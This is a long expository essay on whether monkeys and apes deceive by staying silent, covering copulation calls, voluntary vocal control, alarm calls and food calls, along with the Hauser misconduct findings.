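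The studies also measured the audience differently. Some females interacted so rarely that Fallon could not rank them, so she counted mothers as a substitute for dominant females. But many of the mothers near a high-ranking mother would be her subordinates, and she would have little to fear from them. Mixing these listeners with higher-ranking ones could hide a real effect. Fallon's model also did not test whether female listeners mattered more when the partner was a high-ranking male, where the earlier effect had been clearest.

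However, the missing ranks cannot explain the whole disagreement. Townsend and colleagues also found fewer calls when more adult females were in the party, whatever their rank, and Fallon's measure is quite close to that one.

The earlier result may also have been a fluke, since it was a modest effect in five females, and such effects often disappear in larger samples. The later study had no data on female ranks, so it can't rule out that low-ranking females sometimes fall silent near higher-ranking ones. But it does make it unsafe to say that female chimpanzees generally do this.

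### Calls and fertility at Gombe

Fertility also seems to influence calling. Massaro, Boehm and colleagues (2018), in *Copulation calls of female chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) signal fertility*, analysed 1,168 matings at Gombe National Park, Tanzania, from 1976 to 2015. Females called more often in the last week of their reproductive cycle, when they are most likely to conceive. Massaro and colleagues took this to support the idea that calls are an honest signal of fertility. Males can see a female's swelling, but a call may reach males who are out of sight. Mating also has disadvantages for a male, including the risk of attack by rivals, so he would benefit from knowing when it is likely to produce offspring.

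This conflicts with the hormone results from Budongo. Townsend and colleagues could date ovulation precisely, but each of their comparisons used only five cycles. The Gombe sample is far larger, though a week is a coarse measure of fertility. The females' partners might also explain some of the Gombe pattern. Males compete hardest for a female around ovulation, so high-ranking males may get more of the matings then, and at Budongo females called more with high-ranking males. Calling could therefore rise near ovulation without signalling it, and the analysis would have to allow for the partner's rank to rule this out.

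If the Gombe result is right, researchers would have to compare matings from the same part of a female's cycle to show that listeners cause her silence. Different animals may be near her as she approaches ovulation, and her calling may change at the same time for another reason.

### Bonobos call more when the alpha female is present

Bonobos, the chimpanzee's closest relatives, often have sex with partners of their own sex, and females sometimes give copulation calls when they do. In *Female bonobos use copulation calls as social signals*, Clay, Pika and colleagues (2011) found that females called more with males than with females, and more with higher-ranking partners of either sex. Because sex between females cannot lead to conception, they concluded that the calls had taken on a more general social function.

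Clay and Zuberbühler (2012), in *Communication during sex among female bonobos*, examined whether the audience affected calling. They observed 674 sexual contacts between females, most of them without calls. For six females, they could compare contacts with and without the group's alpha female as a bystander. On average, these females called in 54 per cent of contacts when she was there and 22 per cent when she was not. The presence of the alpha male, other dominant females or subordinate females had no significant effect on calling.

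The researchers also ran 90 trials in which they controlled which females were together. Females again called more when the alpha female was present. The callers in these trials were four low-ranking females, and the audience test pooled their contacts, so it has the same weakness as the simpler tests at Budongo. The observational result is less vulnerable to this problem because that analysis compared each female with herself.

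Clay and Zuberbühler suggest that a low-ranking female calls to advertise sexual contact with a dominant partner to the group member whose opinion matters most. Consistent with this idea, low-ranking females called most when a high-ranking female had invited them to have sex. Neither the length of the contact nor whether the caller was physically above or below her partner explained the calls, so physical stimulation alone is an unlikely cause.

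Bonobos called more when a high-ranking female was listening, whereas chimpanzees in the first Budongo study called less. The bonobos were quieter when the alpha female was away, but there is no reason to think they were hiding anything then. They may have had less to gain by calling. A change in calling with the audience can therefore show that the audience matters without showing that the quieter animals are concealing something.

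### Olive baboons that hardly ever called

The quietest females in this research were captive olive baboons in France. In *Female copulation calls vary with male ejaculation in captive olive baboons*, Vaglio, Ducroix and colleagues (2020) studied three troops, each with one male and several females. The females called in 15 of 128 mounts (11.7 per cent). Earlier studies of the species, cited in the paper, found females calling in 47.4 and 62 per cent of matings.

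The paper's figures are inconsistent. The counts for the three troops add up to 143 mounts, but the stated total is 128. The difference of 15 equals the number of calls, so 128 may be the number of silent mounts. In that case the females were silent in 89.5 per cent of mounts, about the same share as if the total were 128. The discrepancy over ejaculation is more serious, since the troop counts add up to 13 mounts with ejaculation and the stated total is 92. Vaglio and colleagues' main result is that females called more when the male ejaculated, and that the phase of the female's cycle made no difference. It is hard to know how much weight to give this result when the two counts of ejaculations differ so much.

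Vaglio and colleagues suspect that social factors influenced the calls, but they did not test the effect of an audience. They note that if females call to attract more mates, a troop with a single male may be misleading, because the females have no other full mating partner and could interact with males in neighbouring enclosures only through fences. If so, the females were quiet because calling would have gained them little. There was also no second male inside the enclosure from whom they could have been hiding a mating. The team also say ejaculation might trigger a physical response in the female that makes her call.

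The function of the calls is no clearer in wild olive baboons. Bouquet, Stephan and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing functions of copulation calls in wild olive baboons*, compared three explanations using matings in Kibale National Park, Uganda. The evidence fit sperm competition better than the idea that females use calls to choose their mates, and direct competition between males seemed unlikely. But much of the variation in calling remained unexplained, and the researchers consider the possibility that the calls have no function.

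### Male chimpanzees' gestures and a watching rival

Male chimpanzees usually invite a female to mate by gesturing. Unlike a calling female, a subordinate male can choose between a silent signal, such as presenting his genitals, and a noisy one, such as shaking a branch. If he wants to avoid being noticed by a dominant male who is looking elsewhere, he should choose a silent one.

*Gestural Communication and Mating Tactics in Wild Chimpanzees* reports that six males of the Sonso community gestured less when a rival was facing them. Their gestures were more often silent when the rival faced away, and more often noisy when he was watching or absent. A rival who is already looking can see a silent gesture, so the higher share of noisy gestures while he watched does not count against concealment.

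The researchers nevertheless doubt that the males were trying to deceive a watching rival when they gestured less in front of him. Females were less willing to approach at those times, so gesturing may have been less effective. They interpret the noisy gestures as a way to pressure reluctant females. The researchers call their conclusions preliminary because the males gestured in only 37 of 935 two-minute samples, and most of the data came from the two youngest and lowest-ranking males.

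### When does a quiet mating count as withholding?

Copulation calls in chimpanzees and bonobos clearly vary with the social setting. The effect of the partner's rank is the best supported, since it appeared in both Budongo studies and in bonobos. Listeners also seem to matter, but which ones matter, and whether they increase or reduce calling, differs between species and between studies of the same community. Nobody has yet shown that females stay silent to keep a listener uninformed.

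The Budongo females were silent in 64 per cent of matings in the first study and 52 per cent in the second, so a single silent mating is no evidence that a female withheld a call she would normally have given. To establish withholding, researchers would have to show that a female calls less than she otherwise would, with the same partner and at the same stage of her cycle, when a particular dominant female is close enough to hear. They would also want to know whether dominant females at the same distance attack less often after silent matings than after noisy ones. The four attacks that Townsend and colleagues recorded are only a start on this second question.

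Even strong results of this kind would fit level 1 deception, as in the geladas and macaques, if a female can hold back a call at all.

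## Can a monkey or ape choose to stay silent?

"The female suppressed her call" is a stronger claim than "the female did not call", because it implies that she would have called but held back. She might instead have been silent because nothing prompted her to call or because she was too frightened. Researchers sometimes use the stronger word when they have only observed silence. Vaglio and colleagues, for example, write that their captive baboons "suppressed" calling, but they observed only that the females seldom called.

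Marmosets, which are small South American monkeys, call at different rates from one recording session to the next. *A model of marmoset monkey vocal turn-taking* (2024) attributes this to changes in arousal, the situation and other internal processes, so a marmoset that calls less than it did the day before may not be deliberately suppressing its calls.

### The view that calls are involuntary

Many researchers used to think that monkeys and apes could not hold back a call, because their calls were involuntary expressions of emotion, like a human cry of pain. If so, they also could not call without feeling the right emotion. Hage and Nieder (2013) describe the main evidence for this view in *Single neurons in monkey prefrontal cortex encode volitional initiation of vocalizations*. Damage to Broca's area, a region of the frontal lobe, severely impairs human speech, but damage to the cortex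 has little or no effect on monkeys' spontaneous calls, which seem to come from a network in the brainstem.

Taylor, Adue and colleagues (2024), in *The motivation to inform others*, count Jane Goodall's 1986 book on the chimpanzees of Gombe among the works that describe calls as driven mainly by emotion. But Goodall also thought chimpanzees could learn, with difficulty, to stifle a call. Her best-known example is an adolescent male named Figan, who waited at her camp until the older males had left and was then given bananas. His excited food calls brought the males running back, and he lost the fruit. When he got bananas in the same way a few days later, he made no loud sound, but observers could hear calls deep in his throat, and he almost gagged.

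Those sounds make Figan a better case of suppression than any of the silent matings, because they are evidence that he was about to call. They also fit a weaker version of the involuntary view, in which a chimpanzee can sometimes block the sound but not the urge to make it. However, this is an anecdote about one animal, and simple learning could explain it.

### Teaching monkeys to call on cue

Hage and Nieder tested the involuntary view by training two male rhesus monkeys to call for water. The monkey started each trial by grasping a bar, which made a white square appear on a screen, and then had to stay silent for one to five seconds. In 80 per cent of trials, a red or blue square followed, and the monkey had three seconds to call for its reward. In the other 20 per cent, called catch trials, the white square stayed for another three seconds and the monkey had to remain silent. If it called,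 the screen turned blue and the trial ended.

Hage and Nieder used coloured squares because the colours had no emotional significance for the monkeys. In earlier studies, macaques and a gibbon had called in response to food, but they may just have been excited by it. The researchers also taught one monkey to coo and the other to grunt, so that the result would not depend on the emotion that goes with one type of call.

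They measured each monkey's accuracy with a statistic called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(proportion of coloured squares that drew a call) − z(proportion of catch trials that drew a call)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. A monkey that called equally often in both kinds of trial would score 0. The researchers set the threshold for success at 1.8, and the two monkeys averaged 3.3 and 4.7. A monkey would score about 3.3 if it called at 95 per cent of the coloured squares and in 5 per cent of the catch trials.

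This is good evidence that monkeys can start a call voluntarily, but weaker evidence that they can hold one back. The monkeys had learned to call when a coloured square appeared, so in catch trials, when none appeared, there may have been no call to suppress. The grunting monkey never called spontaneously while the researchers were recording. The cooing monkey's silence is better evidence of restraint, because it cooed unprompted between trials (70 times in one session) but rarely in catch trials. It may have been restraining itself, or the task may have held its attention.

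### Brain activity before a call

During the task, Hage and Nieder recorded from 956 neurons in the monkey counterpart of Broca's area and in the neighbouring premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements. They compared trials in which the monkey called when it saw a coloured square with trials in which it saw one and stayed silent. In 147 neurons, activity before the call differed from activity at the same point in the silent trials. Among the neurons that became more active, those in the counterpart of Broca's area peaked on average more than a second before the call, and those in the premotor cortex just before it.

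For 17 of these neurons, the researchers could compare cued coos with spontaneous coos from the same monkey. The two kinds of coo sounded very similar, but the neurons were on average more active before the cued ones, so they were not just driving mouth movements. Coudé, Ferrari and colleagues had already found neurons that responded during trained coos but not spontaneous ones (*Neurons Controlling Voluntary Vocalization in the Macaque Ventral Premotor Cortex*, 2011).

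Gavrilov and Nieder (2021), in *Distinct neural networks for the volitional control of vocal and manual actions*, tested macaques that had learned to switch between a call and a hand movement in response to arbitrary cues. Most of the neurons that responded signalled either the coming call or hand movement, but not both. Neural activity before a call might reflect the expectation of a reward or a general readiness to act, but a general readiness would not explain this selectivity.

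*Cognitive control of complex motor behavior in marmoset monkeys* reports that marmosets also learned to call in response to arbitrary visual cues, and that one learned within a few months to switch between two types of call. The frontal cortex is also active when marmosets call without training. Zhao and Wang (2023), in *Frontal cortex activity during the production of diverse social communication calls*, recorded from marmosets that were exchanging calls and found that activity changed with each of the four main call types. This is evidence that the frontal cortex is involved in natural calling, but it does not show that the calls are voluntary.

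The January 2026 review *Investigating the role of the left inferior frontal gyrus in language evolution* treats voluntary control of calls in monkeys and apes as established. It cites evidence that they can fit calls to the context and switch between call types, which is control over which call to give and when. In Hage and Nieder's silent trials, the monkey had ignored the cue, so those recordings cannot identify neurons that stop a call.

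### Marmosets that stop in the middle of a call

An animal that cuts a call short comes closer to suppressing it, because a call that has begun was obviously ready. In the University of Tübingen's *Monkey Vocabulary* (2018), Steffen Hage's group describes recording thousands of marmoset calls and interrupting them with bursts of white noise at irregular intervals. The marmosets often broke off in the middle of a "phee", a long whistle that researchers had taken to be a single unit. They stopped only at certain points, which suggested that a phee is a chain of units lasting about 100 milliseconds each.

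The marmoset brain can stop a call partway through, at least between units, but this may not involve choice. *Marmoset monkeys use different avoidance strategies to cope with ambient noise* (2023) describes the shortening of calls during noise as a reflex. The same marmosets also produced fewer phee syllables during the noise and continued to do so after it ended. The researchers regard that change as adaptive rather than reflexive.

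An experiment could combine the two methods. Researchers would train a monkey to call when it saw a coloured square. In a few trials, they would follow the square almost immediately with a second signal that meant "don't call". If the monkey stayed silent in those trials but called in nearly all the others, it would probably have cancelled a call it was already preparing.

### Baboon grunts and chimpanzee screams

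Researchers can't tell when a wild animal has a call ready, but they can test whether calling depends on who is listening. In *To grunt or not to grunt*, Silk, Roberts and colleagues (2018) report on 16,830 approaches among 32 female olive baboons in Kenya. The approaching female began with a quiet grunt about 12 per cent of the time. When she did, the odds that she would then threaten or intimidate the other female were almost three-quarters lower. Silk and colleagues conclude that a grunt signals peaceful intentions.

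Female baboons grunted most when that signal would be most useful. The odds of a grunt were 4.6 times as high when the other female had a young infant, which female baboons are keen to handle. The odds were about a fifth higher when the other female ranked lower than the caller, and so had more to fear, and about a fifth lower when she was the caller's mother or daughter.

Silk and colleagues describe the females as deciding whether to grunt or remain silent. Their results show that grunting depends on the listener, but emotion could account for some of this. A female attracted to an infant may both grunt and act gently because of that attraction. As with the Budongo matings, a single silence is not evidence that a female suppressed a call.

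Chimpanzees may change how a call sounds as well as whether they give it. Slocombe and Zuberbühler (2007), in *Chimpanzees modify recruitment screams as a function of audience composition*, analysed 84 bouts of screaming by 21 victims of aggression in the Budongo Forest. Victims of severe attacks (chases and beatings) gave longer and higher-pitched screams than victims of threats. During severe attacks, screams lasted 0.58 seconds on average when any listener ranked equal to or above the attacker, and 0.39 seconds otherwise. Other features of the screams also changed in the same direction as they did when attacks were worse. The screams of victims of mild aggression hardly changed with the audience.

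The attacks were not worse when a powerful listener was present. The attacker made physical contact in 11 of 31 severe attacks with such a listener and in 7 of 11 without one. The mere presence of a superior does not explain the victims' behaviour either, since somebody in the audience outranked the victim in 41 of the 42 severe attacks. Slocombe and Zuberbühler conclude that victims take account of the rank relationship between the attacker and the listeners. However, the main comparison was between 12 victims with a powerful listener and 9 others without one, so differences between individuals may have contributed. The prospect of rescue might also make a victim more agitated.

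If the screams do exaggerate, they could be functional deception, but only if exaggerating benefits the victim. Bystanders who gave support usually ranked at least as high as the attacker, so a victim has good reason to appeal to them. Victims received support in 10 of the 31 severe attacks with a powerful listener and in 2 of the 11 without one, but the difference is not statistically significant. Even a clear difference would not have shown that exaggeration works, because the victims who did not exaggerate also had no powerful helper nearby.

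### Do chimpanzees warn companions who have not seen a snake?

Some vipers stay in one place for weeks and are very hard to see, so a chimpanzee that finds one can usefully warn others. For *Wild chimpanzees inform ignorant group members of danger* (2012), Crockford, Wittig and colleagues placed model vipers in front of wild chimpanzees at Budongo. According to the Max Planck Society's *I know something you don’t know* (2011), the 33 chimpanzees observed gave more alarm calls when their companions had not seen the snake or had not been there for earlier calls.

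In *Chimpanzee Alarm Call Production Meets Key Criteria for Intentionality*, Schel, Townsend and colleagues (2013) began with the more basic question of whether chimpanzees direct alarm calls at anyone at all. They used the philosopher Daniel Dennett's scale of intentionality. At zero order, a chimpanzee calls just because it is frightened. At first order, it calls because it wants the others to do something, such as move away from a snake. At second order, it calls because it wants them to know that the snake is there.

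The researchers hid a model python made with real skin beside forest paths and pulled it into view with fishing line as a chimpanzee approached. They ran 27 trials and distinguished three alarm calls: quiet "soft huus", louder "alarm huus" and harsh "waa barks". They then applied criteria that psychologists had developed for human infants' gestures and others had since used for ape gestures.

| Criterion | What observers look for | What the chimpanzees did | How it could happen without a goal |
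|---|---|---|---|
| Social use | Calling depends on who is present | They were more likely to increase alarm huus and waa barks when a friend arrived | A friend's arrival is exciting |
| Audience checking | The caller looks at a listener before calling | They looked at another chimpanzee more often before alarm huus and waa barks than before soft huus | The sight of a companion sets off the call |
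| Gaze alternation | The caller looks back and forth between the listener and the danger | Nine of 12 did this around their calls, eight of them at a higher rate than when they were not calling | A nervous animal looks around more |
| Persistence | Calling continues until it has achieved something | They tended to stop once all the others were safe | Companions near a snake keep the caller agitated |

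Schel and colleagues accept that each kind of behaviour could have a simple explanation, and base their argument on the combination. Alarm huus and waa barks met most of the criteria tested, although some of the evidence is limited. Both calls increased in only nine of the 87 pairings between a newcomer and a chimpanzee that had already seen the snake.

The evidence for voluntary control is weaker for soft huus. Of the seven chimpanzees tested both alone and in company, five gave soft huus immediately even when they were alone, so these calls may be part of a startle response. This raises a problem for the earlier viper study, because Schel and colleagues consider soft huus comparable to the quiet "alert hoos" that Crockford and colleagues had recorded. Schel and colleagues suggest that a moving python startled the chimpanzees more than a motionless viper did, and that the calls may come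 under voluntary control once the shock has passed.

### Why the criteria show a goal of changing behaviour

The criteria cannot distinguish a caller that wants to change what others do from one that wants to change what they know. A chimpanzee that wants its friend to keep away from a snake, but has no idea that the friend has a mind, will call when the friend arrives, watch the friend and go on calling until the friend is out of danger. A chimpanzee that wants its friend to know about the snake will do the same. Schel and colleagues counted a listener as safe if it had reacted to the snake, was up a tree or was more than ten metres away, so a friend that had wandered off without noticing the snake would have counted as safe. Schel and colleagues therefore claim only first-order intentionality, and even that may be a selfish wish for company in a frightening situation.

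An alarm call may inform others even if the caller does not intend it to. *Information transfer efficiency differs in wild chimpanzees and bonobos* (2020) reports 41 further experiments with model snakes. Among late arrivals, 94 per cent of the chimpanzees had heard a call before they saw the snake, compared with 62 per cent of the bonobos. The late-arriving chimpanzees were also much less likely to be startled. Natural selection could favour calls that inform others, whether or not the callers understand that they do so.

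To test whether callers respond to what a listener knows, researchers need situations in which the listener's knowledge varies but its behaviour does not. Schel and colleagues doubt that the viper study met this condition. Callers with ignorant companions had often just discovered the snake themselves, so fear may have made them call more. One comparison avoided this problem by looking only at callers that already knew about the snake. They called more to companions that had heard alarm calls but not seen the snake than to companions that had seen it. But a companion that has not seen the snake may walk towards it too confidently, which may itself alarm the caller.

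Crockford, Wittig and Zuberbühler (2017), in *Vocalizing in chimpanzees is influenced by social-cognitive processes*, answered this by replacing the companion with a hidden loudspeaker. As a chimpanzee walked along a path, the loudspeaker played either an alert hoo, which chimpanzees give to snakes, or a similar "rest hoo", which is unrelated to danger. The chimpanzee then came to a model viper. In 21 trials with ten chimpanzees, the animals gave more alert hoos after hearing a rest hoo than after hearing an alert hoo, and were more likely to look back and forth between the snake and the loudspeaker. The loudspeaker played only one bout of calls, so the chimpanzees could not have been reacting to a companion's movements. They also called at a slower rate after a rest hoo, which would be unexpected if they were simply more startled.

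This is the best evidence here that chimpanzees adjust their calls to what a listener has noticed, but Crockford and colleagues leave open whether the callers were thinking about what their listeners knew. The chimpanzees may have relied on learned associations, or they may have judged that a companion that had not reacted to the snake was in danger, without considering what it knew.

Taylor and colleagues tried to remove differences in experience by using a danger that the chimpanzees could not have met before, a large mechanical spider. Nine males first saw it alone. Four then saw it alone again, and the number that called fell from three to one. The other five saw it again with companions nearby, and the number that called rose from two to three. With so few animals, the difference in calling was not statistically significant. The males with companions did look at the spider for significantly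 longer, about 19 seconds compared with 10, which might help others to find it. But all the companions were seeing the spider for the first time, so the experiment could not separate the effect of their ignorance from the effect of having company. The researchers also did not assign the males to groups at random, and those they tested alone twice may already have been less sociable.

### What would count as choosing silence?

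The alarm-call studies cover animals that give warnings, and a chimpanzee that calls less to companions who already know about a snake is not hiding anything from them. But the criteria used in those studies could be adapted to silence. A female chimpanzee that chose to mate quietly might first check for particular listeners, and might call once they had gone.

A frightened female might do the same. Traces of the call itself, like the sounds in Figan's throat, would be better evidence. Small microphones on collars might pick up such sounds during matings that seem silent from a distance, and researchers could then check whether the sounds are more common when a dominant animal is close enough to hear.

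## Is keeping quiet about food a form of deception?

Silence about food is easier to study than silence during mating, because researchers can decide when an animal finds something to eat. Many monkeys call when they find food, and others often hurry over, so a finder that keeps quiet may eat alone. In 1992 the psychologist Marc Hauser published a field experiment suggesting that rhesus monkeys attack companions they catch keeping quiet about food. He thought the quiet monkeys were deceiving the others.

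### What happened when rhesus monkeys found food

Hauser worked with the rhesus monkeys of Cayo Santiago, near Puerto Rico. In Discover's *Morals, Apes, and Us*, he later described how his team looked for lone monkeys and gave each one a small stash of food. The monkeys first looked around, and a few waited a long time before creeping towards the food in a crouch. Only about half of all the monkeys given food called.

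*Food-associated calls in rhesus macaques (Macaca-mulatta) .2. Costs and benefits* (Hauser and Marler, 1993) gives more detail, probably about the same trials. The food was either coconut, which the monkeys especially like, or monkey chow. Finders called in 45 per cent of the trials with food and in none of the control trials, in which they found sticks. Females called in a higher proportion of trials than males. Finders called more for coconut than for chow, and mostly used different calls for the two foods. Hungry finders called at a higher rate but did not change the type of call.

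When a monkey called after finding food, others rushed towards it, and more came than when the finder was silent. But silent finders received more aggression than callers, and silent females also ate less. Hauser's magazine account adds that the attacks on silent finders were more severe. *The Evolution of Morality*, a teaching site from SHIPS Education, lists the aggression as biting, hitting, chasing and rolling, and reports that other monkeys frequently discovered the silent finders.

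Whether silence benefits a finder depends on how often others discover it. In an invented example, a caller eats 60 per cent of its food on average, while a silent finder eats all of it if nobody comes and 20 per cent if somebody does. Silence is then the better choice only if others discover the finder less than half the time. In the actual trials, the lower intake of silent females suggests that silence was a poor choice for them on average. It is therefore puzzling that finders were silent in more than half of the trials. This may be partly because males had less to lose, since Hauser and Marler report the loss of food only for females.

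Hauser's team first suspected that monkeys that found food were attacked because they ranked low, but high-ranking finders were attacked too. Hauser and Marler concluded that food calls are honest signals of having food, and that monkeys apparently punish companions that fail to call.

In a second experiment, the team gave food to 26 peripheral males, outsiders moving between groups. None called. They went straight to the food and ate it there or ate a little and carried the rest away. Other monkeys sometimes found them with it but never attacked. Hauser suggested that the rule about calling applies only to established group members, and that punishing an outsider for staying silent once is not worth the risk of a fight.

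### Do the misconduct findings cover these papers?

In August 2010 Harvard University announced that it had found Hauser "solely responsible" for eight instances of scientific misconduct. According to Harvard Magazine's *Scientific Misconduct, and Its Aftermath* (2010), three involved published papers, one from 2002 and two from 2007. The other five involved studies that were never published or that the researchers corrected before publication. Hauser resigned in 2011.

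The US Office of Research Integrity published its own conclusions in the Federal Register's *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2012). The 2002 paper reported that tamarin monkeys could tell a new pattern of syllables from a familiar one. Half of the data in its main graph were fabricated, because the tamarins never heard the familiar pattern in the test. Hauser retracted the paper in 2010. In one of the 2007 papers, he reported that 31 of 40 rhesus monkeys approached the box a person pointed to, when the records showed 27. The other stated that the researchers could identify every monkey by its markings, when they could identify only half. Hauser and a co-author later repeated both experiments with complete records and got the same results.

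The remaining findings concern unpublished experiments and early drafts. In one playback experiment with rhesus monkeys, Hauser recoded 201 trials that an assistant had already coded. His codes differed from the assistant's in 36 trials, and 29 of those changes favoured his prediction. Hauser neither admitted nor denied misconduct.

Neither Harvard's announcement nor the federal notice names the food-call papers of 1992 and 1993, and nothing in the notice indicates that anyone examined them, so the investigations neither faulted nor cleared them. In a statement reported by The Harvard Crimson, Hauser complained that people had come to question all of his work instead of the few studies at issue. Doubt about the food-call papers is still reasonable, because several of the findings against him concern how he scored monkeys' behaviour, and the food experiments also relied on observers to score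 what the monkeys did. An internal Harvard report that the Boston Globe obtained in 2014 also describes cases in which he changed data to produce a desired effect, according to the Globe story quoted in Language Log's *ICYMI*.

A replication by another team would do most to settle the matter, but none seems to exist. In 2009 Wheeler knew of only two studies of withholding in free-ranging primates, Hauser's and a later one on capuchins. Hauser and Marler's paper doesn't count as a replication if it describes the same trials.

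### Why might monkeys attack a silent finder?

Even if the result is sound, it may not show punishment. As with the gelada leaders' attacks, that depends on whether the victims change their behaviour. Researchers would have to show that a monkey attacked for keeping quiet is more likely to call the next time it finds food.

The attackers may simply have wanted the food. Chancellor and Isbell threw pairs of apple pieces into the enclosures of 15 large groups of captive rhesus macaques, in 297 trials (*Punishment and competition over food in captive rhesus macaques, Macaca mulatta*, 2008). The pieces ranged from raisin-sized to egg-sized. The odds that monkeys would fight as they went for the food were 5.3 times as high for large pieces as for small ones. Aggressive incidents also rose, from 159 in the five minutes before the trials to 417 in the five minutes after. In 126 trials, the monkey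 that got the food threatened, chased or attacked others that came near.

Chancellor and Isbell call this last behaviour punishment, and think it may discourage others from competing next time. The monkey with the food was the aggressor in their experiment but the victim in Hauser's. They did not record calls, so their study does not test Hauser's idea directly. But the food landed in the open, so concealment can hardly explain the fights over it.

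Some of Hauser's results are hard to explain as simple competition for food. Callers attracted more competitors than silent finders did, yet received less aggression. Rank made no apparent difference, although dominant monkeys should take food from subordinates more often than the reverse. The peripheral males also had food that others could have fought them for, but this is weaker evidence because they ate quickly or moved off, and a strange male may be dangerous to attack.

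Calling might also protect the caller. For *The function of food-associated calls in white-faced capuchin monkeys, Cebus capucinus*, Gros-Louis (2004) observed capuchins and ran experiments in which she put out food. Capuchins that called on finding food were less likely to be approached by others that could see them. Those that had kept quiet were more likely to start calling when approached by a higher-ranking animal than by a lower-ranking one, and finders that called to a higher-ranking animal received less aggression. Calling did not depend on the amount of food or the age and sex of the audience, though one would expect it to if the capuchins were inviting others to share. Gros-Louis suggests that the call announces ownership.

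If rhesus calls work in a similar way, other monkeys attack silent finders because they have not claimed their food, not to punish secrecy. Calling drew rhesus monkeys in, though, whereas it seemed to keep capuchins away. A rhesus call could still calm the monkeys that arrive.

Another problem with comparing callers and silent finders is that Hauser's team controlled which monkeys got food but not which ones called. A monkey that saw a hostile companion might have kept quiet out of fear and then been attacked by that companion, in which case its silence would not have caused the attack. An experimenter could address this by hiding a loudspeaker near silent finders and playing each finder's own recorded food calls in half of the trials. If the call itself matters, other monkeys should attack less often in those trials.

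### When does silence mislead?

Even clear evidence that the silent monkeys were punished would not show that they had deceived anyone, because animals might attack a companion for being selfish. Donald Owings and Eugene Morton raised a related objection in 1998. According to Wheeler, they argued that a call that gives away the caller's food is altruistic, and that an animal that withholds it is not necessarily cheating.

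The usual reply is that silence misleads when listeners have learned to expect a call. Imagine two groups of monkeys whose members forage out of sight of one another. In both groups, any given companion has a 20 per cent chance of having just found food. Finders call 95 per cent of the time in the first group and 5 per cent of the time in the second. No monkey in either group gives a food call without food.

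A monkey listens for a companion and hears nothing. If *f* is the chance of food before listening and *c* is the proportion of finders that call, the chance that the quiet companion has food is:

P(food | silence) = *f*(1 − *c*) / [*f*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *f*)]

The top line covers companions that have food and keep quiet. The bottom line adds those that are quiet because they have none. For comparison, the table applies the same invented 20 per cent to the calling rates that Hauser reported.

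| Group | Finders that call | Chance that a quiet companion has food |
|---|---|---|
| First imagined group | 95% | 1% |
| Rhesus monkeys in the main experiment | 45% | 12% |
| Second imagined group | 5% | 19% |
| Peripheral rhesus males | 0% | 20% |

In the first group, silence is almost as informative as a signal that there is no food. Suppose checking on a companion is worth the walk only if the chance of food is above 10 per cent. A listener in this group stays where it is, which would be the right response if there were no food, and a silent finder eats undisturbed. Searcy and Nowicki's conditions for deception all hold. In the second group, the listener learns almost nothing from the silence and goes to check, as it would have done anyway. A silent finder there has only declined to help the others, so Owings and Morton's objection applies.

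The monkeys do not have to calculate any of this. They only have to learn that checking on quiet companions seldom pays.

The example also shows that silence carries information only if a silent monkey is less likely to have food than monkeys in general. Silent monkeys in both groups usually have no food, simply because most monkeys have no food most of the time. But in the second group they are no less likely to have food than the others, so listeners would gain nothing by attending to silence.

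Rhesus monkeys fall in between. Fewer than half of the finders called, so a listener could not safely treat silence as proof that there was no food, but it might still look elsewhere first. The peripheral males resemble the second group. If listeners know that such males never call, the males' silence misleads nobody. This could also be why other monkeys left them alone, though Hauser's explanation and the danger of attacking them are at least as plausible.

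A defender of Owings and Morton could accept the arithmetic but object that silent finders benefit in both groups. Calling attracts competitors, so a monkey that doesn't call avoids some competition whether or not its silence misleads anyone. Silence has an additional benefit only in the first group, where it keeps away listeners that would otherwise have come to check. The silence is functional deception only if that additional benefit helps to explain why it exists. Neither punishment of silent finders nor evidence that they eat more would show this.

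Hauser and Wheeler both argue that withholding should be more common than false signalling because it is harder to detect. A monkey that gives a food call when there is no food attracts the animals that will discover this. A silent finder is caught only if another animal comes across it while it still has food. This is a good reason to expect more silent finders than false callers, but it doesn't show that silence deceives more animals. As more finders keep quiet, listeners have less reason to expect a call, and each silence misleads them less. Withholding is also hard for researchers to detect, so they can't easily count cases to test the prediction.

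### Capuchins that delay their calls

Tufted capuchins are closer to the first imagined group. Di Bitetti (2005), in *Food-associated calls and audience effects in tufted capuchin monkeys, Cebus apella nigritus*, hung platforms with pieces of banana in the forest for a wild group to find. Finders called at 81 per cent of 57 platforms with fruit and at none of five empty ones. If the starting chance that a companion has found food is again 20 per cent, its silence would lower that chance to about 5 per cent.

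Listeners also seem to know what the call means. In earlier playback experiments by Di Bitetti, capuchins moved quickly and directly towards the loudspeaker in almost half of the trials when it played food calls, but not when it played similar sounds. Gros-Louis also played food calls to white-faced capuchins, but could not tell whether they connected the calls with food (*Responses of white-faced capuchins (Cebus capucinus)*, 2004).

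In Di Bitetti's study, capuchins that found food on a platform called sooner when more companions were nearby and later when the others were further away. Females waited longer than males. Di Bitetti concluded that the capuchins may be withholding information deceptively, because a finder that delays its call can eat more before the others arrive.

Pollick, Gouzoules and de Waal (2005), in *Audience effects on food calls in captive brown capuchin monkeys, Cebus apella*, interpret the same pattern as support for the ownership explanation, because a finder has no need to claim its food until another monkey is close enough to take it. They tested each of 12 captive females alone, with a single companion, and with the rest of her group watching. If this explanation is right, low-ranking females should call most, because they have the most trouble keeping others away. The highest-ranking females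 did call least, about 16 times per test compared with about 50 for the others, but there were only two of them.

The captive females called more for larger amounts of food, even when they were alone, so excitement probably accounts for some of the calling, but not all of it. When the females called more, their calls did not always have the acoustic features that go with greater arousal. In Di Bitetti's study in the wild, animals that found food were less likely to call when food was scarce, although a banana should have been more exciting then. This fits withholding, because keeping quiet would have been more valuable when food was scarce. But the group may also have been more spread out in the lean season, with fewer listeners nearby to call to.

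An animal that finds food may also keep quiet to avoid scaring away live prey, a reason that has nothing to do with its companions. White-faced capuchins called more than four times as often when feeding on fruit as when feeding on insects, according to *Cognitive Components of Vocal Communication*, and captive pygmy marmosets called less when given live mealworms. But Gros-Louis found that the capuchins she studied also called less for eggs, which can't escape, so the risk of scaring prey can be only part of the explanation.

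A capuchin that finds food may delay calling to keep the food secret and then call to claim it. Secrecy alone would not easily explain why the finder calls once others are near, whereas if the call served only to claim the food, the absence of rivals would be enough to explain the delay. But a capuchin could benefit from both by eating quietly while the others are far away and calling to protect its claim as they approach. It would need only to have learned that early calls bring company and that calling to a nearby rival prevents trouble, which is level 1 at most.

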